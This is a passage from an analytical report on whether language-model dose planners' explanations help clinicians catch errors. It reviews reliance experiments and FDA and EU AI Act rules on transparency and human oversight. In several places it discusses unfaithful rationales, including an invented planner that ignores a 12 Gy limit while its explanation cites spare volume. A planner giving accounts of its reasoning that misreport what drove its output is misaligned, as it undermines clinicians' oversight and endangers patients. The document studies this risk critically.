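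## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

A planner could pass every ablation and hint test and still be unsafe if the physicist who reads its rationales approves bad plans along with good ones. Testing whether reading rationales helps physicists catch errors requires a different kind of experiment, in which people judge a system's outputs and the researchers know which ones are wrong. No one appears to have published such an experiment with a dose planner. The closest study used a language model planner, but the participants were lay people and the task was a robot puzzle.

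### A planner that was right half the time

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, recruited 30 people online and showed them plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Participants had to accept correct plans and reject incorrect ones, and they earned a bonus for judging well. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. One was Fast Downward, a classical planning program, whose plans were always correct. The other three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. The first version gave only a plan, the second added an explanation, and the third let participants pick one of two lines in the plan, then rewrote the plan from that line on.

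| Planner | Correct judgements out of 2 | Trust after the outcome or rewritten plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 1.76 | Not significantly different from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Explanations raised the share of correct judgements from 76% to 88% (p = 0.020), but this result may not apply to planners that explain themselves. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was right. In a typical explanation, the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball to its room. Participants read this before they accepted or rejected the plan, whereas with the basic version they had to decide before learning the outcome.

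People judged better once they had the answer, but still got about one judgement in eight wrong. A real planner can't supply explanations like these, because a model that had detected the error in its plan could have fixed it. The result is better evidence for an independent checker that reports a fault and its location than for explanations from the planner itself.

The high score for Fast Downward should also be interpreted carefully, because someone who accepted every plan without looking at it would have scored 2 out of 2 with Fast Downward and 1 out of 2 with GPT-4o.

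Rewriting did not help people judge the plans. They scored slightly lower with it than with the basic version and trusted the planner slightly more, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a planner they could revise would correct itself, but the same model produced the revised plan, which was not guaranteed to be better. If this effect is real, it is a serious concern for planners that clinicians direct through dialogue, because a physicist who has just asked for a change may feel that she has already checked the plan. Thirty people judging two plans each are too few to settle the question, and choosing between two lines is not much like telling a planner what is wrong.

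### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Much better data on reliance come from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a question-answering system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed her own answer.

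When physicians reconsidered the questions with CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

To separate good reliance from bad, Chanda and colleagues used two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

adoption rate = (wrong at first, then switched to right advice) / (wrong at first, advice right)

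resistance rate = (right at first, then kept that answer) / (right at first, advice wrong)

The technical name for the adoption rate is relative AI reliance, and the resistance rate is called relative self-reliance. Both rates exclude decisions where the physician and CORA were initially both right or both wrong. Perfectly appropriate reliance would make both rates 100%. A physician who always follows CORA would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who ignores it would have the reverse.

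| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but almost always kept it when no citation did. Although the numbers are small, the 95% confidence intervals for how often physicians kept the right answer don't overlap (17% to 53% with such a citation, 79% to 100% without).

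The right-hand column accounts for only 17 of the 23 abandoned answers. CORA must also have been right in the other six, so wrong advice can't explain them. Some people change a correct answer just because somebody asks them to reconsider.

The same counts show why average accuracy is a bad measure of error catching. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at the start and the other was wrong. CORA was right in 171 of them, so a physician who always accepted CORA's answer would have been right in 78% of these decisions without catching any of its errors. The real physicians ended up right in 141, or 64%. Average accuracy would be misleading in the same way for a dose planner that is usually right.

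### What the citation result can and cannot show

Chanda and colleagues recorded which citations the physicians *thought* were supportive, rather than assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so other explanations are possible. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and those would both appeal to physicians and have plenty of text that seems to support them. A physician who was already leaning towards CORA's answer may also have rated its sources more favourably, since she rated them after seeing the answer and just before her final decision. In that case, her change of mind would have caused the rating, not the other way round. An experiment that varied the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately would distinguish between these explanations, and Chanda and colleagues propose one.

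It was reasonable for the physicians to rely on the citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when most did not. But a cue that is usually right does not help people catch errors when it is wrong, and it may lead them to stop looking for them.

CORA gave an option and cited passages as evidence for it, but gave no reasoning, so the study doesn't test whether rationales mislead physicians. It is closer to the case of a planner that quotes an earlier plan or a dose figure to support its recommendation. The proton planner did this when it quoted the reference plan's dose correctly but got the weight wrong. Chanda and colleagues say that physicians could not reliably tell a passage on the right topic from one that proved the answer. A physicist could similarly take a correctly quoted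 dose as proof that the recommendation is right.

### Reasoning traces and false trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested rationales on people who could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems. They gave high school graduates eight questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance examination, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 participants and saw a different kind of explanation.

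| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

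Palod and colleagues found that false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the chain of thought. These figures don't fit very well with their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them and significantly increase false trust. They report no significance tests in the main text.

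The table supports a different conclusion, that the explanations models usually give did not help people reject wrong answers, which is what matters for a safety check. Reading the chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument had a similar effect, though it may have slightly increased acceptance of wrong answers.

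Arguments for and against did best, with 46.9% of wrong answers accepted, compared with 54.2% when there was no explanation. But each figure comes from roughly 100 judgements, and chance alone would often produce a seven-point gap, so support for this promising idea is still weak.

The last column of the table shows how participants rated each explanation for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided argument, although there was the least reason to think it faithful, since a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written it after the fact. They gave the lowest ratings to the text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer.

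Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. A confusing chain of thought may be a sign that the model is having difficulty. This is a reason to be careful with planners that tidy up their reasoning before showing it, since they could remove a useful warning.

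These participants were not clinicians, and half of the answers they saw were wrong, a far higher error rate than in any system a hospital would use. Other experiments had broadly similar results. Palod and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

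### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

The best evidence on the other side is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others each got advice from GPT-4 in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

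Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those given a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list. They were specialists with an average of 13.6 years' experience, and they typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from options. This test is much more realistic than the examination questions and deserves a lot of weight.

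Spitzer and colleagues say that explaining the reasoning helped physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. That part is less convincing. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, so one group simply had better advice in one case out of 20. This could account for a good part of the 7.2 points. A regression that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured the chain of thought. However, when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. (They point out that this also removes cases in which the advice made the most difference.)

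The most direct measure of error catching is how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis. They did so 30.4% of the time when they saw the chain of thought. When they saw the diagnosis with only a few accompanying words, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether those words were correct. So the step-by-step explanation didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice. They probably gained from getting better advice and from being more willing to accept it when it was correct, as the students did.

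The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still chose that entry between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. The list included alternatives, which might be expected to make people more critical, but it gave a reason for each entry and none against the first.

Earlier research on image-reading AI also found little benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, which counts melanomas and harmless lesions equally, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations produced no further significant gain. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. It reached 88.5% when the AI also highlighted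 regions of the scans, but this further gain was not significant.

Wrong advice, by contrast, has led clinicians into many errors in experiments. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues studied reliance on wrong AI advice in a randomised experiment with written cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up its credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience reduced the effect, but a senior physicist could still be misled.

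### Trust can move while accuracy stays put

Developers often measure clinicians' trust rather than whether they catch errors, because trust is easier to measure. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools such as literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators. Across 315 cases taken from examinations and similar sources, the physicians preferred the reasoning with visible tool use 84.1% of the time, rising to 89.6% on questions about treatment. The most common reason was that the model had looked up and cited the literature.

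With its tools, the model was right in only 34.9% of these cases. The physicians also ranked its final answers against those of two systems without tools, and they put 49 of its 205 wrong answers (23.9%) first. For the same model without tools, they put 67 wrong answers (27.4%) first, a difference too small to draw a conclusion from. A wrong answer ranked at random would come first a third of the time, and ranking an answer above two others is very different from treating a patient with it, so these rankings are weak evidence of the over-reliance that Yan and colleagues describe. The study does show that physicians like reasoning with visible tool use a great deal, even from a system that is wrong about two times in three.

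*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of trust changing on its own. In the study, 22 clinicians each diagnosed 40 cases of lung conditions with advice from a conversational system, which presented its explanation as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the system was wrong.

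| Format | Diagnoses correct | Average time | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 s | 4.17 |

Clinicians trusted highlighted text far more than the table but did no better with it. Several who preferred it said they knew the format from other conversational systems. An interface designer could therefore raise a planner's trust scores by a point by replacing the table with highlighted text, without improving safety.

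The accuracy figures can't rule out a real difference between formats, because clinicians chose from only three options and almost everybody was right. The study also had no group that worked without an explanation. Chu and colleagues found that clinicians took longer when the system was less reliable, averaging 102 seconds compared with 88. This is sensible, but if people check a system less as it proves reliable, they will be checking least when a good planner makes a rare serious error.

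### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

These results look less contradictory if one considers the effort of checking the system's answer. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats over-reliance as partly a choice. People weigh that effort against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier than doing the task oneself.

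The experiments fit this account. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanation was harder to understand, they ignored it and over-reliance rose. Over-reliance fell when a bonus gave them more reason to get the task right. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians similarly defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

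The students in Palod and colleagues' study were given explanations that were hard to check, because finding the mistake in a page of advanced physics is nearly as difficult as solving the problem. Participants who said they already knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation.

One of Yan and colleagues' cases shows how a doctor can quickly check a model's explanation. A woman with poorly controlled asthma has a very fast heartbeat. The usual drug is adenosine, and the model without tools recommended it. The model with tools flagged the asthma, retrieved a guideline that warns against adenosine in such patients, and changed its recommendation to verapamil, which was the right answer. A doctor can confirm the asthma in the patient's record and the warning in the guideline in under a minute. The doctor doesn't need to trust the model or know whether the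 asthma really caused it to change its recommendation. Checking these two facts is enough to catch the error if either is false.

Explanations can also do harm by making a plan easier to accept. A fluent paragraph can lead a tired clinician to stop checking. If checking the explanation takes as long as redoing the work, the explanation has only made the plan easier to accept.

### Approving a dose plan while the patient waits

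None of these experiments involved dose plans, so applying them to radiotherapy takes some inference. But the effort needed to check a planner's explanation is easy to work out. With a radiosurgery patient waiting, a physicist cannot make a second plan from scratch to compare with the planner's, but she can read a dose report in a couple of minutes. The table lists some sentences a planner might write and how much effort she would need to check each one.

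| Sentence in the rationale | How she could check it | Does the sentence save her effort? |
|---|---|---|
| "Coverage is now 95.5%." | Read the dose report | No, she has to read the report anyway |
| "You asked for less dose on the left, so I tightened the left cochlea." | Remember what she meant | Yes, a mistake is obvious in seconds |
| "The target includes a 3 mm margin." | Look up the department's rule | Only if the screen shows the rule beside it |
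| "Sparing the cochlea further would cost coverage." | Run the optimiser again with a stricter limit | No, unless the software has already done the run |
| "I raised the priority because there was room under the 12 Gy limit." | Repeat the model's run many times with a different limit | No, she can't check this before treatment |

The last two sentences sound the most like explanations, but she can do the least with them. The most useful sentence is a dull one about how the planner interpreted her request.

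An explanation's length also affects how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner misreads the physicist's request in 2 plans out of 100. Reading the full reasoning takes 20 minutes per plan and would reveal 90% of these mistakes. Reading a single line that shows her request beside the changed setting takes 15 seconds and would reveal 80%. Over 100 plans, reading the full reasoning would take about 33 hours and catch 1.8 errors on average, while reading the single lines would take 25 minutes and catch 1.6. Nobody in a busy department will spend the 33 hours, so in practice physicists will either read the short line or not check the plan at all.

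This also suggests why developers shouldn't expect much from showing clinicians a model's whole chain of thought, even a perfectly faithful one. Reading the chain of thought would take time that clinicians need for the dose report when they are approving a plan.

### Judging first, and other remedies

A popular remedy for over-trust is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the system's. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this, and they still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Judging first is therefore not sufficient. It may still be better than seeing the advice straight away, but the study had no group that saw the advice first for comparison. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which physicians either saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first. Both arrangements led to better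 diagnoses than conventional resources did, but this doesn't show whether judging first helps physicians reject wrong advice.

Judging first is also harder to arrange for a plan than for a diagnosis, because a physicist can't write down a set of beam intensities the way a physician can write down "rosacea" in a few seconds. But before opening the plan, she can record which organ matters most for this patient, what she would give up to protect it, and roughly what dose she expects it to receive. She can then read the dose report before the rationale. This takes a minute or two, and it makes the planner's text less likely to determine what she counts as a good plan. It would also leave a record of her view before the advice, which is needed to calculate an adoption or resistance rate.

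Another remedy is to have the model argue against its own answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that in medicine a model should set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Palod and colleagues' results tentatively support this. But the counterarguments have to be real, since offering radiologists five diagnoses, each with its own supporting reason, seems to have made them less critical. For a dose plan, the planning system could supply the counterarguments instead of the model: the goal with the least room to spare, the organ whose dose rose most since the last attempt, and the nearest alternative plan with what it would gain and lose. A physicist can check all of these without relying on the model's explanation.

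Training clinicians about AI is also popular, with mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work in which language models may have helped physicians more when paired with such training. But Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which flawed suggestions lowered the accuracy of physicians who had been trained. Clinicians who know that a system makes mistakes still have to work out which plans contain them.

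Simply making people more suspicious can lead them to reject good advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues, who tested several ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models. The methods reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. In a radiotherapy department, clinicians would send back good plans while patients wait.

The effort argument suggests changing the rewards for checking instead. After 200 good plans in a row, a physicist's careful checks have only caused delay. A department could occasionally add a faulty plan to the queue, tell staff that it does this, and use safeguards to keep the planted plans from reaching patients. Physicists would then find errors often enough to stay in the habit of checking. Vasconcelos's result with bonuses gives some reason to expect this to work, though nobody seems to have tried it with a language model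 planner. The department would also learn what share of the planted errors its staff catch, which surveys of trust don't measure.

Conversational planners may need a safeguard because people tend to enjoy conversation more than they gain from it. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, participants found the conversational explanations more helpful but scored about the same. If asking for a change makes a physicist feel that she has checked the plan, the software should repeat every limit check after each request and show her which figures got worse, including any she didn't ask about.

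Testing this on real planners would be fairly simple. Researchers could give physicists a mix of correct and faulty plans, attach the planner's rationale to a random half of each kind, and count how many of each kind they approve. The study would need to be larger than existing studies of plan review such as Nealon and colleagues', which had 40 planted errors in each condition. Reviewers in that study caught 68% of the errors without a checklist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 80%, a new study would need about 200 reviews of faulty plans with the rationale and 200 without, and somewhat more if each physicist reviews many plans. The correct plans are just as important, because a rationale that led physicists to reject more plans, whether correct or faulty, would also raise the catch rate.

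## What medical device rules require

Neither American nor European device rules specifically require a trial like that before a company shows physicists a planner's rationales. The rules mostly require information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, its accuracy and the conditions in which it performs badly. A company could describe its planner fully and correctly without anyone knowing why the planner set a priority of 140 for a particular patient.

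### The American exemption for reviewable software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Two law firms, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), discuss the four criteria for this exemption. In plain words, they are:

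1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
2. The software displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

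The fourth criterion concerns individual outputs, but it is only a condition for the exemption. A company whose software does not meet it can still sell the software as a regulated device.

The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. Critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. The FDA has now relaxed its approach to some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. A language model therefore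 faces the same four criteria as any other software.

A treatment planning system almost certainly cannot qualify. It fails the first criterion because it calculates dose from the patient's scans. The FDA's classification rules also already list treatment planning programs as part of a radiation therapy system, which is a class II (medium-risk) device.

The exemption applies to software functions rather than whole products, so a developer might argue, with some merit, that the language model is a separate function because it receives a table of doses rather than the scan itself. But those doses come from an analysis of the patient's scan, and a planner that enters settings and starts the optimiser does more than recommend. The developer would have a better case with a tool that only suggests a new priority for a dosimetrist to type in, though the FDA might well reject that too.

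### Would an unfaithful rationale pass the test?

Suppose such a tool did meet the first three criteria, and it suggested raising the target's priority from 100 to 140 and wrote that the 12 Gy volume is 2 cc below its limit. Whether this lets the physicist independently review the basis for the suggestion depends on what "basis" means.

It could mean the clinical grounds for the recommendation. The physicist can confirm in the dose report that coverage is too low and that there are 2 cc to spare, then decide for herself whether to try a higher priority. On this reading, the tool could pass even if the spare volume did not influence the model.

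"Basis" could instead mean whatever led the software to its recommendation. An unfaithful rationale would then fail the requirement, because it would give her the wrong thing to review. If the model had picked 140 because she mentioned that a colleague usually picks it, she would be checking the spare volume when she should be questioning her colleague's habit.

I think the first reading fits the statute better. The criterion is meant to keep clinicians from relying on the software, and a physicist who can use the dose figures to justify the change isn't relying on it, whatever happened inside the model. But fluent text alone still wouldn't meet the criterion. A sentence such as "a higher priority should gain the missing coverage" gives the physicist nothing to review unless she can run the optimiser, and if she accepts it because it sounds right, she is relying on the software.

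The criterion also depends on the maker's intent, which is a weakness. In the reliance experiments, clinicians often followed wrong advice that came with apparent support. A maker could sincerely intend physicists to review every suggestion and still sell a tool that leads them to accept some without review.

### What regulators mean by transparency

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint guiding principles called *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device clearly reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic (how it produced an output). Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic.

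The regulators want makers to communicate the logic behind an output "when available", so a device can be transparent in their sense without it. The principles are not binding, and they do not set a test for whether the logic is available. The fact that a language model planner gives a rationale shouldn't be enough to show that its logic is available. A maker that has never tested its planner's rationales doesn't know whether they report the planner's logic, and it would be more accurate to tell hospitals that the logic is unavailable.

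The FDA has also taken outside advice on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose recommendations are not binding. The committee's first meeting, in November 2024, was about how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In November 2025, it discussed generative AI devices for mental health.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments. The paper gives some idea of the FDA's thinking, but it isn't draft guidance, as the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses. The FDA is considering grading devices on two scales, clinical significance and autonomy. A radiosurgery planner would probably rank high on clinical significance, because a wrong dose can do permanent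 damage in a single session. Its autonomy would depend on the design. A planner that runs ten rounds by itself is more autonomous than one that waits for approval after each change.

The paper also proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. Because a planner could pass such an assessment without giving rationales, the proposal is much closer to the view that safety should rest on validation than to the view that a device must explain its plans.

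Some of the FDA's ideas apply to planning through dialogue. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is looking at how to assess risk across realistic conversations, because a long exchange can move from giving information to directing action. The SAGE study used a single standard request, so it would not count as such an assessment. The FDA is also asking whether a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" makes a device for patients any less directive. Similarly, a line under every plan telling the physicist to check it may do little to reduce the planner's influence.

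Another FDA idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This seems poorly suited to radiosurgery, because radionecrosis can appear many months after treatment, and by then a hospital might have treated dozens more patients with the same planner. Monitoring would still help detect changes in the underlying language model, which another company may have built and may update.

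Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The groups have a good point about rationales, because a developer can test whether they are faithful before selling the planner, which a physicist can't do while a patient waits.

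### Has the FDA authorised such a planner?

At least one device close to a language model planner has FDA clearance, according to its maker. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for what it calls the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. In the company's example, the blood glucose of a patient with type 2 diabetes drifts out of range. The platform detects the trend, starts adjusting the patient's insulin within limits a physician has approved, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's notes.

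This design would be a language model planner if the language model set the insulin dose. If fixed rules set the dose and the model only talks to the patient, the design is more like GPT-4 reporting QRisk3 scores. The difference affects what a rationale would have to explain, because anyone can read a fixed rule.

FDA clearance normally means the agency has found a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so in either case it would not show that the software's explanations are faithful. No company appears to have announced clearance for a language model that plans radiotherapy or surgery.

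### Information and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates medical devices under its Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, AI is high-risk if it is both a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires assessment by an outside body. Only a narrow group of devices that makers may certify themselves can avoid the high-risk classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). A dose planner is unlikely to be in that group, because EU device rules put software that directly influences a therapeutic radiation machine in class IIb, which requires an outside assessment.

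In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the Act's term "safety component". AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance or convenience no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health still does. A maker couldn't class its chat window as user assistance if the chat changes dose settings. The case is less clear for a window that only rewords a solver's results, though a wrong sentence there could still lead a physicist to choose a worse plan. The definition doesn't matter if the company sells the planner as a medical device in its own right, because the planner is then the product rather than a component.

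Articles 13 and 14 of the Act come closest to addressing explanation. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, here the hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

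That last requirement means describing any explanation feature, but it doesn't require building one. If a planner displays only new settings and doses, there would be little to describe. Under the general requirement, hospitals must be able to interpret the output. A physicist can do that if she knows what a plan's figures mean, how reliable they are and when the planner tends to go wrong, even if she doesn't know what caused the model to output 140. Courts could take a stricter view, but they have had no occasion to do so because the article does not yet apply to medical devices.

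Article 14 requires human oversight. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to reject the output and stop the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this unusual use of a psychological concept in law. They describe an uneven split of responsibility between makers and the organisations that use the systems, and discuss how hard the duty will be to enforce. A maker could show that it put a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, but it is much harder to establish whether a physicist is still aware of the warning at the end of a long shift.

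A persuasive rationale could undermine the oversight that Article 14 requires. If the maker presents the text as a tool for interpreting the plan, and the text misreports why the planner chose its settings, the physicist will find it harder to notice unexpected behaviour. In the earlier example of two planners with the same rationale, one ignored the 12 Gy limit while writing about the spare volume, so someone overseeing that planner would be better off without the rationale.

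### Dates and possible exemptions

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They delay the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, a year later than originally planned. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

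Device makers had wanted a larger change. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the industry association's campaign to have the requirements applied only through device law. Machinery makers won that arrangement, but device makers did not.

The EU could still reduce these duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify cases in which a product's own legislation already gives equivalent protection. For those products, it may limit parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, provided that overall protection does not fall. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to move medical devices to the part of the Act that now covers machinery. If legislators adopted it, the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

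Products already on the market don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling its first planner in March 2028, for example, can keep selling the same model after August without meeting them. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, since the new one might plan differently and its plans might relate differently to the rationales it gives. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

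### Can a patient demand an explanation?

Under the AI Act, a person has the right to ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role in an individual decision and the main elements of that decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

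Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, so being a medical device does not bring a system under Article 86. A triage device could fall under both annexes, but a radiosurgery planner would fall under Annex III only if someone also used it for a purpose listed there. Otherwise, a patient with radionecrosis could not use Article 86 to get an explanation of the plan.

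Data protection law may help the patient in some cases. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 applies only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already provide a right to explanation. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it should not cover a dose plan that a physicist has genuinely reviewed. However, in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a department that approved every plan without reading it.

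If she succeeded, a merely plausible rationale should not be enough. In 2025, the court held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can ask for the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. This comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Articles 13 and 14, but both cases concerned credit, and applying them to a treatment that a doctor had approved would be a stretch.

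Mesinovic and colleagues suggest that data protection and national healthcare laws could make explainability a regulatory requirement even for systems that only advise. They cite the view that clinicians must sufficiently understand the medically relevant factors involved in a model's output. For a dose plan, a good dose report and a clear list of goals could do much to meet this standard. As they present it, the standard does not clearly require an account of what caused the model's choice.

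### One planner under both sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to sell the planner from the invented iteration in the United States and the EU. This version also accepts typed requests. The company would have to treat it as a regulated device in both markets. For the EU version, sold after August 2028, the instructions for use would need to include at least:

- **Purpose:** for example, planning radiosurgery for adults with a single brain metastasis.
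- **Accuracy:** how often its plans met the dose goals in testing, and how they compared with plans made by people.
- **Known risks:** cases where it did worse, such as tumours near the brainstem or vaguely worded requests.
- **Explanation feature:** what the rationale is, and what information it can and can't provide about a plan.
- **Oversight:** which checks the physicist must make, and how she can reject a plan or stop a run.
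- **Logs:** how the hospital can collect, store and interpret the record of each run.

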